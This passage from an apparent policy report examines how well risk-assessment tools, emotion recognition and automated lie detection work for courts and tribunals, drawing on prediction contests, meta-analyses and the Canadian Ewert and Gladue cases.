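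Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, meaning the improvement over a regression that used only the most useful fact. The median improvement was 0.01, and for 31% of outcomes the simple regression did better. Skill was unusually high for height, but a regression on sex and the child's height percentile at age nine predicted almost as well as the elaborate model. Anyone buying a prediction tool could ask how it compares with a simple regression, because a court may not need the tool if age and the number of earlier arrests predict nearly as well.

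These results do not transfer directly to bail. The survey's forecasts covered six years, while pretrial tools predict outcomes over weeks or months, and agencies often have far more cases to learn from than the 2,121 families in this analysis. Cantrell and colleagues used only half of the sample so that they could repeat the work on the other half, and the figures may change. But their test was easier than real use in one respect, because all the children came from the same generation, whereas a deployed tool is used on people whose circumstances may have changed since its developers collected the data.

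A second recent study used much more data and made predictions over a shorter period. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reported a contest in which 147 researchers predicted which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One version of the contest used a survey with 1,382 known outcomes, and the other used government registers covering about 5.9 million people, with records of income, education, housing and family ties.

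| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Share of those parents whom the best model identified | 66% | 64% |
| Share of its predicted parents who had a child | 91% | 55% |
| Best F1 score | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 score of a basic demographic model | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The F1 score combines the second and third rows. Births were more common in the survey sample, so the survey and register scores are not directly comparable. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model still did no better than the survey model. A fine-tuned language model and another large neural network, both trained on the registers, scored 0.57, slightly below a conventional method based on decision trees. Adding more people beyond about 100,000 brought only small gains.

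The survey had the advantage of asking people whether they intended to have children. A model using only that answer scored 0.64, and most of the survey entries scored no higher. The PSA's developers, by contrast, found that interviews added nothing to the court record. The value of asking people seems to depend on the outcome being predicted. A defendant also has more reason than a survey respondent to give the answer that helps him.

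### How much of the error is chance

Births are unusual among outcomes because medical research gives some idea of how much they depend on chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and intentions were known exactly. They left three things to chance: how long a couple takes to conceive, whether the pregnancy survives and whether contraception fails. They then trained a model on the simulated data. Under their assumptions, no model could predict births with a higher F1 score than this one.

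The ceiling on the F1 score was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers, depending on whether contraceptive failure accounts for 17% or 1% of births. The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score, and chance accounts for 0.06 to 0.14 of that, or roughly 25% to 58%. For the registers, chance accounts for about 9% to 29% of the shortfall. These shares are rough because they were calculated from the published figures, not measured separately, and F1 can't be split exactly into parts. By this estimate, chance in reproduction explains a substantial part of the error, but better data or methods might remove some of the rest.

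Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to treating any such ceiling as fixed. They divide a prediction's error into four parts:

error = wrong model + badly measured outcome + missing or badly measured facts + chance

Researchers can in principle reduce every source of prediction error except chance. But nobody can observe the error due to chance separately, because the error that remains after today's best effort may also come from facts that nobody has yet measured. A claim that an outcome is unpredictable therefore applies only to predictions from particular information. The Dutch simulation has this limitation too, as Sivak and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the differences in fertility that they treated as luck may be genetic, so the real ceiling on prediction could be higher. They also left out luck in work, health and relationships, which could make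 it lower.

Some evidence suggests that new information can improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its full title claims results close to or better than those from genetics or expert assessment. Freiesleben and Zezulka also cite research that predicted hourly wages for people in their forties with an R² of 0.53. They conclude that the Fragile Families results support low expectations of predictions from the data usually available, especially for young and marginalised people, but do not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable.

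Interviews with families show more concretely what the data lack. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from the survey, focusing on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. Some survey answers were too coarse or wrong. The survey also missed some facts, such as one girl's strong support from people outside her immediate family. And some important events happened after the survey had collected its data.

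A court could sometimes do better than the survey, because a social worker might find the girl's supporters and correct a mistake in the file, but no adjudicator can know about an event that has yet to happen. Yan and Rahal's argument is a good reason to seek better data, but it does not help a vendor whose current tool predicts badly. A court has to decide with the information it can lawfully and practically get, and a promise that accuracy will improve is not evidence about the defendant.

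### How accurate deployed tools are

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing, Fazel and colleagues found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 among the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people. They could pool results for four tools.

| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUC |
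|---|---|---|
| PCRA, used in American federal supervision | 2 | 0.73 |
| Static-99, for sexual offending | 4 | 0.66 |
| LSI-R, for general reoffending | 6 | 0.64 |
| PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist | 2 | 0.62 |

Desmarais and colleagues call the accuracy of pretrial tools "good to excellent", while Fazel and colleagues describe sentencing tools as poor to moderate. These descriptions differ more than the underlying numbers do, so a court should ask for the numbers as well as who did the study. Fazel and colleagues found that small studies and those involving a tool's developers tended to overestimate the tool's performance. They rated 14 of the 16 main studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because of unsuitable analysis.

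Only two of the 36 sentencing studies reported calibration, and both tested the Static-99. In the larger study, which followed 17,455 men in the United States, the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 that the records showed. The other study found 130 for every 100, but with so much uncertainty that the true figure could have been 100. These results show that a tool can rank people moderately well while giving percentages nearly twice as high as they should be, but they can't be used to correct a New Zealand court's figures.

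The pretrial review covers only research reported by December 2018, and the sentencing review's search ended in February 2021. Later studies cited by Desmarais and others suggest that pretrial tools predict even new violent crime, which critics thought too rare to predict, much better than chance. But being better than chance is a low standard for detaining someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Pretrial Assessment Research Summary* (2023) reports that close to two-thirds of American jurisdictions in a 2019 survey were using a pretrial tool. Each jurisdiction using one needs recent results from its own cases.

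### What a typical score can justify

In an invented example of what this level of accuracy means for a court, 200 out of 1,000 people will reoffend if released. A tool flags 60% of those 200 as high risk and correctly clears 70% of the other 800.

| | Reoffend | Do not reoffend | Total | Share who reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 240 | 360 | 33% |
| Not flagged | 80 | 560 | 640 | 12.5% |

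The same predictions have an AUC of 0.65, within the range of the real tools, and an R² of only 0.06, which would have looked like failure in the Fragile Families Challenge. R² is low because most of the uncertainty about each individual remains, while the AUC measures only how well the predictions rank people. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* also cautions that R² scores are hard to compare between common and rare outcomes, such as job loss (21% in the Challenge's training data) and eviction (6%).

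Flagged people reoffend at more than two and a half times the rate of the rest, so the flag is informative. It could justify reading their files more carefully or offering them a place on a voluntary programme, because a mistake there does little harm. If the outcome were a missed hearing, it could justify an extra reminder. The score might also support quicker release for people who are not flagged, provided the court accepts that they include 80 of the 200 future reoffenders.

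The flag can't justify a finding that a particular person will reoffend, because two out of three flagged people will not. Detaining everyone with a flag would stop 120 people from reoffending in the community and jail 240 who would not have reoffended. Deciding whether that trade-off is ever acceptable requires a value judgment. A higher AUC would change the numbers, but the judgment would still be needed. A legal test that requires reoffending to be more likely than not would also rule out relying on the flag alone.

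The share of flagged people who reoffend also depends on the base rate. If only 20 of the 1,000 people would reoffend, the same tool would flag 12 of them and 294 others. Fewer than 4% of the flagged people would then reoffend, although the AUC would still be 0.65. A tool moved to a county with less reoffending can therefore keep the same AUC while a much smaller share of the people it labels "high risk" go on to reoffend.

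### Seven objections and the main reply

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these occur together so often that they should be presumed present. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. They consider such a system illegitimate unless its developer shows how it avoids seven flaws.

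| Objection | Example from Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because of predicted reoffending, can make reoffending more likely |
| The recorded outcome differs from the real concern | A health tool predicted medical costs, which are a poor guide to need when access to care is unequal |
| The data come from a different setting | Violent reoffending in some places that use the PSA is less than a tenth as common as in its development data |
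| Social outcomes are hard to predict | The developer of a hospital tool claimed an AUC of at least 0.76, and an outside study found 0.63 |
| Accuracy differs between groups, and technical repairs may leave the inequality in place | Oregon withdrew a child-protection tool after criticism of racial bias in a similar one |
| People cannot properly challenge the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data |
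| People may change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys |

The PSA is a useful test of the argument because so much about it is public. Its method is simpler than most machine learning, but none of the seven objections depends on a complicated method. Two of them apply fully. First, the PSA predicts risk but not the effects of supervision or detention, so a local table that turns scores into conditions of release needs its own evidence. Second, even among the people flagged for violence in the development data, only a small minority were arrested for a new violent offense.

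The objection about records is more serious for scores that predict arrests than for scores that predict missed hearings. A missed hearing is close to what the court cares about, while an arrest is a much less reliable sign of an offence. A county can correct for the different setting by counting outcomes at each score and adjusting the percentages, so this flaw seems easier to repair than Wang and colleagues suggest. Small counties may have too few cases to do this. If 1% of released defendants face a new violent arrest, 1,000 cases will contain about ten such arrests, which is too few to check a six-step scale.

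Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools were generally about as accurate for defendants of colour as for white defendants, with three exceptions.

The last two objections are weaker against the PSA than against a secret commercial score. A defence lawyer can recalculate the PSA score by hand and correct a wrong conviction record, although an individual hearing is a poor place to dispute the weights. Defendants can do little to manipulate their age or criminal history. Prosecutors have more influence because they decide which charges to bring, and a pending charge adds three points to the score for new arrests.

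The PSA thus avoids some of the flaws but has others, which is a reason to examine tools one at a time. Wang and colleagues' evidence for a general presumption is also limited. They found 47 applications in 387 reports, articles and web pages, then studied eight they considered especially important. This shows that the flaws are common among prominent systems, but not how common they are elsewhere.

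Defenders of prediction reply that a judge who refuses bail is also predicting, from imperfect information and with no published error rate. The gap between lenient and strict judges in New York shows how much the result can depend on who hears the case. At a talk reported by Harvard Law School, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein said that everyone in the room was "biased and noisy", and cited a study in which only 10% of judges outperformed an algorithm. He also thought that algorithms cannot foresee the effects of social interactions, which is a serious limitation when a case depends on a relationship.

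This reply is a strong answer to the objection that social outcomes are hard to predict, because judges find them hard to predict too. It is a much weaker answer to the objections about records and decisions. If the court is mistaken about what detention achieves, a more consistent forecast of arrest may only make it repeat the mistake more reliably. The two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues put it on whoever introduces the tool, while Sunstein's comparison implies that current practice needs defending as well. Since detention takes away a person's liberty, it seems reasonable to require evidence for both the tool and current practice.

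The reply also assumes that somebody has to make a prediction. A county considering a pretrial tool should compare it with both its judges' decisions and a release rule like Harris County's, which needs no individual estimate of risk.

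## Deciding whether to use inferences about emotion, remorse and credibility

Adjudicators often have to decide whether a person is sorry, afraid or lying, usually without any record that could settle the question. Researchers and companies have built systems that they say can recognise emotions from a face, a voice or a piece of writing, and others that they say can detect lies. Even where the law allows their use, a court needs to know what a system's outputs are based on and whether anyone has been able to check them.

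Remorse matters at sentencing, as in *R v Taylor*, and when a parole board considers release. *Remorse in Parole Hearings* (Bronnimann, 2020) examines the parole setting. Credibility matters whenever witnesses disagree and no document settles the point. An asylum tribunal may have little evidence except the applicant's own account, and must decide whether it is true and whether the applicant's fear of returning is well founded.

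In all of these cases, even a tool that detected feelings perfectly would give the court only part of the answer it needs. An applicant's level of fear may not match the danger they face. An honest witness may be mistaken, and an offender who is truly sorry may still be likely to reoffend.

### From a face to a finding of remorse

Suppose a court films a man while he apologises at sentencing and gives the video to an emotion-recognition system. Software converts the video (the signal) into features, such as how far he lowers his brow or tightens his lips. A model trained on examples that people have labelled then matches the features to a category and outputs, say, "sadness, 70%". The judge still has to decide whether the reported sadness indicates remorse.

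Measuring facial movements is the easiest part. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that software agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit pictures taken from the front. In a 2017 contest with less controlled images, the accuracy of 38 algorithms fell below 83%. Software may have improved since then, but measuring movements can establish only that the man lowered his brow.

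The link between a facial movement and a feeling is much weaker. Barrett and colleagues describe a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, of 76 studies and 4,487 people. On average, people made the expected face, such as a scowl in anger, in only 22% of emotional episodes. An earlier version found that people made the expected face more often than chance for every emotion tested except fear, the one that matters most in asylum cases. Most of the studies didn't report how often people make the same face while feeling something else, so nobody knows how strongly a scowl indicates anger.

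Some newer research gives more support to inferring emotion from faces. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. Faces may therefore carry more information than a search for six standard expressions would find. But a pattern across thousands of videos is weak evidence about one defendant, especially one who knows the judge is watching him.

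Tests in more realistic situations show that people's faces can reveal little of what they feel. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), researchers used an emotion recognition system to analyse the faces of people in an automated vehicle as a pedestrian crossed its path. The system mostly reported neutral faces, and it detected fear least of all. It had read the visible expressions correctly, so people probably felt unsafe without showing it.

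In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents*, Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues (2026) had 20 people hold unscripted conversations with a robot and then say how they had felt. The participants often looked serious while feeling positive emotions, which misled the software that read their faces. A language model that analysed their words did better. But the study was small, and the language model may have had an advantage because the same technology was steering the conversation towards a chosen emotion.

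### Whose label the system learns

In most large sets of training data, observers look or listen and label what a person seems to feel. A model trained on these labels learns to predict what observers would say. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested such models on speech and text and found that they were worse at predicting what speakers said they felt than at predicting observers' labels.

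The models did better when the subject seemed to matter personally to the speaker. In those cases, their judgments of whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant scored about 0.6 to 0.8 on a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. A defendant's apology before sentencing matters to him, but he also has a reason to control how it sounds. According to the same paper, the voice mainly conveys how worked up a speaker is, while the words say more about whether the feeling is pleasant. A system that analyses only tone might therefore detect that a witness is agitated but not whether she is frightened or angry.

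The best evidence for using machines to infer emotion comes from written text. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, asked people to label the emotions in their own writing and compared those labels with the guesses of human readers and language models. Both had significant limitations, but the language models did better than the human readers in nearly every comparison. Human readers did better when they were demographically similar to the writer.

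That comparison works only if writers report their feelings honestly. A court reading a letter of remorse can't assume that the offender is honest, because his report of his own feelings is what is in dispute. He may not have written the letter himself, as the Christchurch arson case showed.

Another problem is that most research on facial expression concerns anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, but not remorse. *So You're Sorry?* (Zhong, Baranoski and colleagues, 2014) defines remorse as a distressing emotion that comes from accepting personal responsibility for harming someone, often with a wish to make amends. This definition includes a belief about responsibility, which facial movements can't show. For example, a defendant may cry because he is sorry for his victim or because he is sorry for himself.

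### What lie detectors learn

Research on detecting lies from words has the same difficulty with labels. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 289 reports and combined the results of 3,653 models. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to an even mix of lies and truths, where guessing would score 50%. Methods that rely on trained people to code statements by hand, for example for level of detail, reach about 70%. Loconte and colleagues therefore suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

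They also estimated how accuracy varied with the method. These estimates are best compared within each group, because they were calculated differently from the overall average.

| Comparison | Type of study or model | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Simpler statistical models | 79.9% |
| | Smaller language models, such as BERT | 83.4% |
| | Large language models | 78.7% |
| Source of statements | Online experiments | 80.5% |
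| | In-person experiments | 62.0% |
| Test | Same dataset as the training data | 81.1% |
| | Different dataset | 76.4% |

The estimate for in-person experiments is so uncertain (45% to 76%) that it is compatible with guessing. The result for large language models may be out of date, since the search for studies dates from March 2025 and most of those studies prompted a general model without training it for the task. Newer models may do better, but a more capable model can still learn the wrong thing from bad training labels.

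Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements that the researchers could verify, such as descriptions of a video. In another 110, the researchers usually told people to lie or tell the truth but had little control over what they said. The most common task was writing fake reviews. Twenty-four reports used a collection of transcripts from real trials. With trial transcripts, researchers typically infer who lied from the court's decision, so honest people whom the court disbelieved are labeled as liars. A model trained on such labels learns to predict whom courts believe.

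A lie told in a laboratory is a poor substitute for false testimony. The participant lies because a researcher asked him to, has little to lose and will probably never have to repeat the story. A witness may have told her story many times to police and lawyers. She may add one false detail to a true account, leave something out, or be honestly mistaken. A truthful witness may still be afraid that nobody will believe her, so signs of strain won't distinguish her from a liar.

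Models also transfer badly from one kind of lie to another. Loconte and colleagues cite research in which a model that could detect lies about opinions did no better than chance on lies about intentions. The mix of lies and truths also affects accuracy. When either lies or truths made up 90% of the statements, the average model was right 83.6% of the time, which is worse than the 90% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer.

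Polygraphs, which record bodily signs of stress, raise similar problems. MIT Technology Review describes a man named Mervilus who offered to take a polygraph test after police accused him of a knifepoint robbery. His mother died in the days before the test, and he was distraught and anxious when he took it. He failed, and the police refused to let him take it again. At his trial, the officer who had tested him called the machine a reliable "truth indicator", and the jury convicted him. The machine could not distinguish stress caused by grief from stress caused by guilt, and the officer's description gave its result more authority than it deserved.

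### The iBorderCtrl trial

The European Union funded a trial of automated lie detection at its borders, which cost 4.5 million euros according to Bacchi (2021). The project, iBorderCtrl, combined lie detection with identity checks, document checks and risk assessment (AlgorithmWatch, *iBorderCtrl*). The plan was for travellers to answer questions on a video call before their journey while software looked for tiny facial movements, or "biomarkers of deceit". Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik criticised the project's assumptions, scientific validation and statistics in *The politics of deceptive borders*.

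As with rare offences, most flags would be wrong if few people lied. If 100 of 10,000 travellers lied and the system correctly classified 75% of liars and 75% of honest people, close to the average that Loconte and colleagues found for text, it would flag 75 liars and 2,475 honest travellers. A flag would therefore be useless as evidence that a particular traveller had lied. A border agency might still think the system good enough for choosing whom to question further, but this would delay thousands of honest people.

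Outsiders could not find out how often the lie detector iBorderCtrl was wrong. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. His own account, *iBorderCtrl*, reports that the court ruled in 2021 that the public could see general discussion of the technology, but that information on this system's false positives and risk of discrimination could be withheld to protect commercial interests. Biometric Update's *EU court rules research can be trade secret* reports that he lost his appeal. A tribunal should not rely on a lie detector whose error rates are secret, because the person accused of lying would have no way to challenge the result.

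### How well people judge lies and remorse

People are not good lie detectors either. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined research on 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths in real time without training or aids. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths and 47% of lies. According to Loconte and colleagues, professionals who regularly assess credibility are also unreliable, although they tend to be confident in their ability.

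Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, tested whether people fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. People do hold doubtful beliefs about lying. Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere think liars avoid eye contact. If wrong beliefs are the main problem, a machine could do better than a judge by learning the right signs, but it faces the same limit as the judge if liars and honest people behave alike. The similar ceiling for hand-coded and automated methods is some evidence that there are few good signs to find.

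Researchers can't score judgments of remorse in this way, but they can ask judges what they look for. Zhong and colleagues interviewed 23 criminal judges in Connecticut and found that some took eye contact as a sign of remorse while others took its absence as one. Some judges were sure they could recognize faked remorse, and one said, "I am in the credibility business." Another thought it "the height of arrogance" for judges to believe they could tell. The judges joined through personal contacts and referrals, so they may not be typical, but their contradictory readings of eye contact can't all be right.

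Such disagreements can put some defendants at a disadvantage. Susan Bandes, in a chapter summarised in the American Judges Association's *Remorse & Judging* (2020), argues that judges interpret body language through unstated rules about what counts as remorse. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) point out that people show remorse differently depending on their culture, education and mental health. According to the Rutgers School of Criminal Justice's *New Research Examines “Remorse Bias” in Legal Decision-Making* (2026), a later review by Berryessa found that criminal history and race can also affect how judges perceive a defendant's remorse.

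### Giving demeanour less weight

The machines' 74% and the humans' 54% come from different tests, so the gap between them is not a good reason to choose the machine. The people judged statements as they heard or saw them, while the models analysed text, much of it fake reviews. Neither test measured the accuracy of a tribunal that can study documents, hear other witnesses and ask further questions.

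Some cases depend on one person's word, and somebody has to decide them. A consistent lie-detection tool with a known error rate might be better than a judge's hunch. To measure that error rate, researchers would have to test the tool on similar testimony whose truth they had established independently. This is very hard to do for asylum claims, because the events often happened in places where nobody can safely investigate. Without such a test, the tool's error rate in these cases is unknown, as the judge's is.

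People's weak results in reading demeanour do give adjudicators a good reason to rely on it less. If a person's manner reveals little about honesty or remorse, having software read it doesn't solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues also cite evidence that defendants whom people perceive as untrustworthy receive harsher sentences, and that people are more likely to perceive someone with an angry-looking face this way. A system trained on observers' impressions could learn the same prejudice.

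A sentencing judge can look at conduct instead, such as an early guilty plea, repayment or treatment. Justice Grice relied mainly on conduct in *R v Taylor*, giving no reduction because the remorse came late and followed a trial. Conduct can also mislead, since a poor defendant may be unable to repay anyone and a late plea may reflect a lawyer's advice. But the defence can answer these points and an appeal court can review them, which they can hardly do with a judge's impression of a defendant's face.

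Judges should also say why remorse matters to the sentence. The belief that remorseful people reoffend less is a forecast, and Zhong and colleagues cite legal scholars who say there is no empirical evidence for it. A judge may instead think an apology deserves recognition because of what it may do for the victim. This is a value judgment, and it can be a reason to hear an apology even if nobody can be certain that it is sincere.

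### Finding contradictions for a person to examine

Software may be more useful for finding things in a statement that a person can then check. Loconte and colleagues suggest using it to code particular features of a statement without judging whether the statement is true. A tribunal could also use a language model to find passages in a long file that seem to conflict. A suggested contradiction is easier to check than a score for dishonesty because the adjudicator can read both passages.

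Suppose an asylum applicant says in her first interview that soldiers took her brother in March, and in her second that they took her cousin in spring. The software shows the official both passages. The official finds that her language uses one word for both relatives and that two interpreters translated it differently. March and spring don't conflict. If the software had only marked her account as inconsistent, both differences would have counted against her.

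Trauma can make an honest account inconsistent. People may remember a violent event in fragments, confuse the order, or mention a sexual assault only after several interviews. They may also describe terrible things without visible emotion. Other inconsistencies arise because an official wrote a summary instead of a full transcript, or because two interviewers asked different questions. Before relying on a contradiction, an official should therefore check any original recording and give the applicant a chance to explain.

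Software that looks for contradictions in testimony is easier for a tribunal to test than a lie detector. Staff could insert known contradictions into copies of old files, then count how many the software finds and how many false ones it reports. They should count separately for interpreted interviews and for people with a history of trauma, because false contradictions are most likely in those cases. The software should also search the government's evidence and point out where the applicant's statements agree. If it looks only for faults in her account, even accurate results will give the official a one-sided picture.

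## Checking that a tool works across cultures and languages

A tool can predict fairly well for a population overall but badly for some groups within it. The majority usually supplies most of the development data, so its results dominate the average. Using the tool on someone from another group assumes that they do not differ "in risk-relevant ways" from the people in the research, as Public Safety Canada's *What We Know and Don’t Know About Risk Assessment* puts it. This assumption can fail in at least three ways, and each needs a different test.

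| What goes wrong | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| A factor means something different in another group | Measure how strongly each factor is linked to the outcome in each group, and have two assessors score the same files |
| Officials record the outcome differently | Compare the record with another source on the same conduct, such as victim surveys |
| The score ranks people less well | Calculate the AUC separately for each group, with its margin of error |

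The same factor can mean different things for different groups. The revised version of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) subtracts two points if a person lived with both biological parents until the age of 16 and adds three if not. In many families, a separation may reflect conflict at home. But Canadian governments took many Indigenous children from their parents and sent them to residential schools, and for those children the same answer reflects government policy. Assessors can also score the same problem differently. When the Government of British Columbia evaluated its own tool, it found that some probation officers scored a problem only if they thought it had contributed to the offending, while others scored it whenever it was present.

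A regression can test whether the same score means the same thing in two groups:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁S + b₂G + b₃(S × G)

Here p is the probability of the recorded outcome, S is the score, and G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. If b₂ and b₃ are both zero, people with the same score have the same probability in both groups. If b₃ is zero but b₂ is not, one group has higher odds at every score. If b₃ is negative, a higher score raises the odds less in the group marked 1. None of these results can distinguish a difference in behaviour from uneven policing or record-keeping, so the recorded outcome needs to be checked separately.

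### The Ewert case

The best-known legal challenge to a tool on these grounds is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He objected to five tools that the federal prison service had used to assess him:

- the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist that assessors also use to predict reoffending
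- the VRAG and a related guide for sexual offenders, the SORAG, which predict violent reoffending
- the Static-99, which predicts sexual and violent reoffending
- the VRS-SO, which predicts sexual reoffending and helps to plan treatment

The last two also appeared in *R v Taylor*, although that case involved the Static-99R, a revised version. Officials had considered Ewert's scores when they set his security level, refused him escorted absences from prison and decided whether to recommend parole.

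Ewert argued that researchers had developed the tools on mostly non-Indigenous people and nobody had confirmed that the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. His expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools were more likely than not to work differently for them, but could not say whether the difference was small enough to tolerate or profound. The government's expert said the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge found her evidence of little help. The prison service had known about the concern since 2000. It had studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, but had done no such research on these five.

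A Canadian statute requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that its information about offenders is as accurate as possible. The appeal court had ruled against Ewert because he had not shown that the tools gave false results. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that he did not have to show this. There was good reason to doubt the scores, and the service had not checked them. If the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners, and stop or adapt their use if necessary. The government had defended the tools as objective and scientifically testable, and the majority considered this a further reason to test them.

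The two dissenting judges read the statute as requiring only accurate records, which a correctly recorded score would satisfy. Ewert also lost his constitutional claims because he had no evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The ruling did not cancel any past decision about him. It requires the prison service to look for a problem with the tools, but it is not evidence that one exists.

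### What researchers have found since

Canadian government researchers have published direct comparisons of how three tools perform for Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. Correctional Service of Canada's *Criminal Risk Index Validation for Indigenous and Non-Indigenous Men* (2023) tested how well a score built from 38 items of criminal history predicted returns to federal custody within three years, using non-Indigenous men as the comparison group. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* tested two sexual-offending risk tools over ten years, using white men as the comparison group.

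| Tool | Indigenous men | AUC | Comparison group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Risk Index | 4,850 | 0.644 | 19,996 | 0.692 |
| Static-99R | 375 | 0.66 | 848 | 0.72 |
| Static-2002R | 101 | 0.61 | 416 | 0.72 |

All three tools were worse at ranking Indigenous men by risk than at ranking white men. But Public Safety Canada found no evidence of cultural bias in the Static-99R, because the tool was well calibrated for Indigenous men. One of the researchers, Hanson, had co-developed the original Static-99. The Static-2002R overestimated reoffending by Indigenous men, and the study advised against using it for them. The AUC for Indigenous men is very uncertain because the study included only 101 of them. If about 20 reoffended, a standard formula gives a range of roughly 0.47 to 0.75, which includes both the 0.5 expected from guessing and the figure for white men.

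The Criminal Risk Index has a different problem. Men with similar scores returned to custody at different rates.

| Score | Indigenous men who returned | Non-Indigenous men who returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 12% | 5% |
| 8–13 | 18% | 13% |
| 14–17 | 28% | 21% |
| 18–21 | 34% | 28% |
| 22 or more | 42% | 35% |

In terms of the regression above, b₂ is positive and b₃ is negative. The Indigenous men had higher rates in every band, but their odds rose only about fivefold from the lowest band to the highest, compared with about tenfold for the other men. The service called the tool's validity "excellent" for both groups, which is hard to accept when Indigenous men with the lowest score returned at more than twice the rate of other men with that score. A single percentage for all men would understate how often Indigenous men returned, which is the opposite of the error Ewert feared. Some of the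 gap may come from closer policing or supervision, which these figures don't measure separately from offending.

Larger reviews give a more favourable picture of some tools. *Too risky to use, or too risky not to?* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2024) combined 91 studies of 22 tools, covering 59,693 Indigenous and 237,729 non-Indigenous people. Most tools predicted moderately well for Indigenous people, but often less well than for non-Indigenous people. The gaps were largest for static measures, which use facts that cannot change, such as past convictions. The PCL-R and the VRS-SO, two of the tools that Ewert challenged, were among those that predicted best and had the smallest gaps, while two of the prison service's own tools predicted worst. Some of the research came from people who had helped write the tools.

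A later meta-analysis, *Risk assessment and recidivism among Indigenous and non-Indigenous persons* (2025), covered 86,409 people in 45 studies of three families of tools. The median correlation between score and reoffending was 0.28 for Indigenous people and 0.29 for the majority. These correlations would correspond to AUCs of about 0.66 and 0.67 if half of each group reoffended and the scores followed a bell curve. The Level of Service scales, widely used to predict general reoffending, may predict less well for Indigenous people. Results also varied by age, gender and region, including between North America and Australasia, so a New Zealand court should not assume that Canadian results apply to Māori men.

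Together, these studies make it hard to defend a blanket claim that risk tools don't work for Indigenous people, or a vendor's claim that an average across all groups proves a tool works for each group.

### The prison service's response

The *Annual Report 2023-24* of the Office of the Correctional Investigator, the prison ombudsman, sharply criticised the service's progress. Six years after the ruling, the service had still not responded to it publicly. The service had commissioned the review by Olver and colleagues, but no validated tool developed for or by Indigenous peoples existed, and none was scheduled. Researchers led by Indigenous scholars at the University of Regina had submitted a proposal for such a tool, but the ombudsman could find no concrete plan to act on it.

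The service has further tested its existing tools. Correctional Service of Canada's *Revalidation of the Custody Rating Scale for Indigenous Men Offenders* (2023) found that the scale, which helps to set a prisoner's first security level, still had predictive validity for Indigenous men. The service's *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) adds that outside academics advised on this work and that staff were developing guidance on how to consider a prisoner's Indigenous social history. The ombudsman had complained that no independent experts had done their own primary research on the scale.

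Indigenous women have tried to bring a class action over the same scale, which they say places them in higher security than necessary. The Federal Court (2023) refused to let them proceed as a class. In March 2025, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld the refusal but allowed the lead plaintiff to amend her claim (Schofield, 2025).

### Gladue reports

Canadian judges also have a way to consider culture in sentencing without a score. In *R v Gladue* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada held that when sentencing an Indigenous person, judges must consider the background and systemic factors that may have helped bring that person before the court, and which sanctions suit their heritage. A Gladue report gives the judge this information as a narrative, usually based on interviews with the person and, where possible, relatives and community members. It may describe residential schooling, removal by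 child-protection officials or the loss of a language, and list the support or healing programmes the community could offer.

The same fact can therefore count in opposite directions. Separation from parents adds points to a VRAG score, while in a Gladue report it may help explain the offending and support a shorter or different sentence. These uses can be consistent, because the score is a forecast and the report also informs a value judgment about blame. Problems arise when a court lets the forecast replace that judgment, or when a reader treats a history of trauma only as proof of danger.

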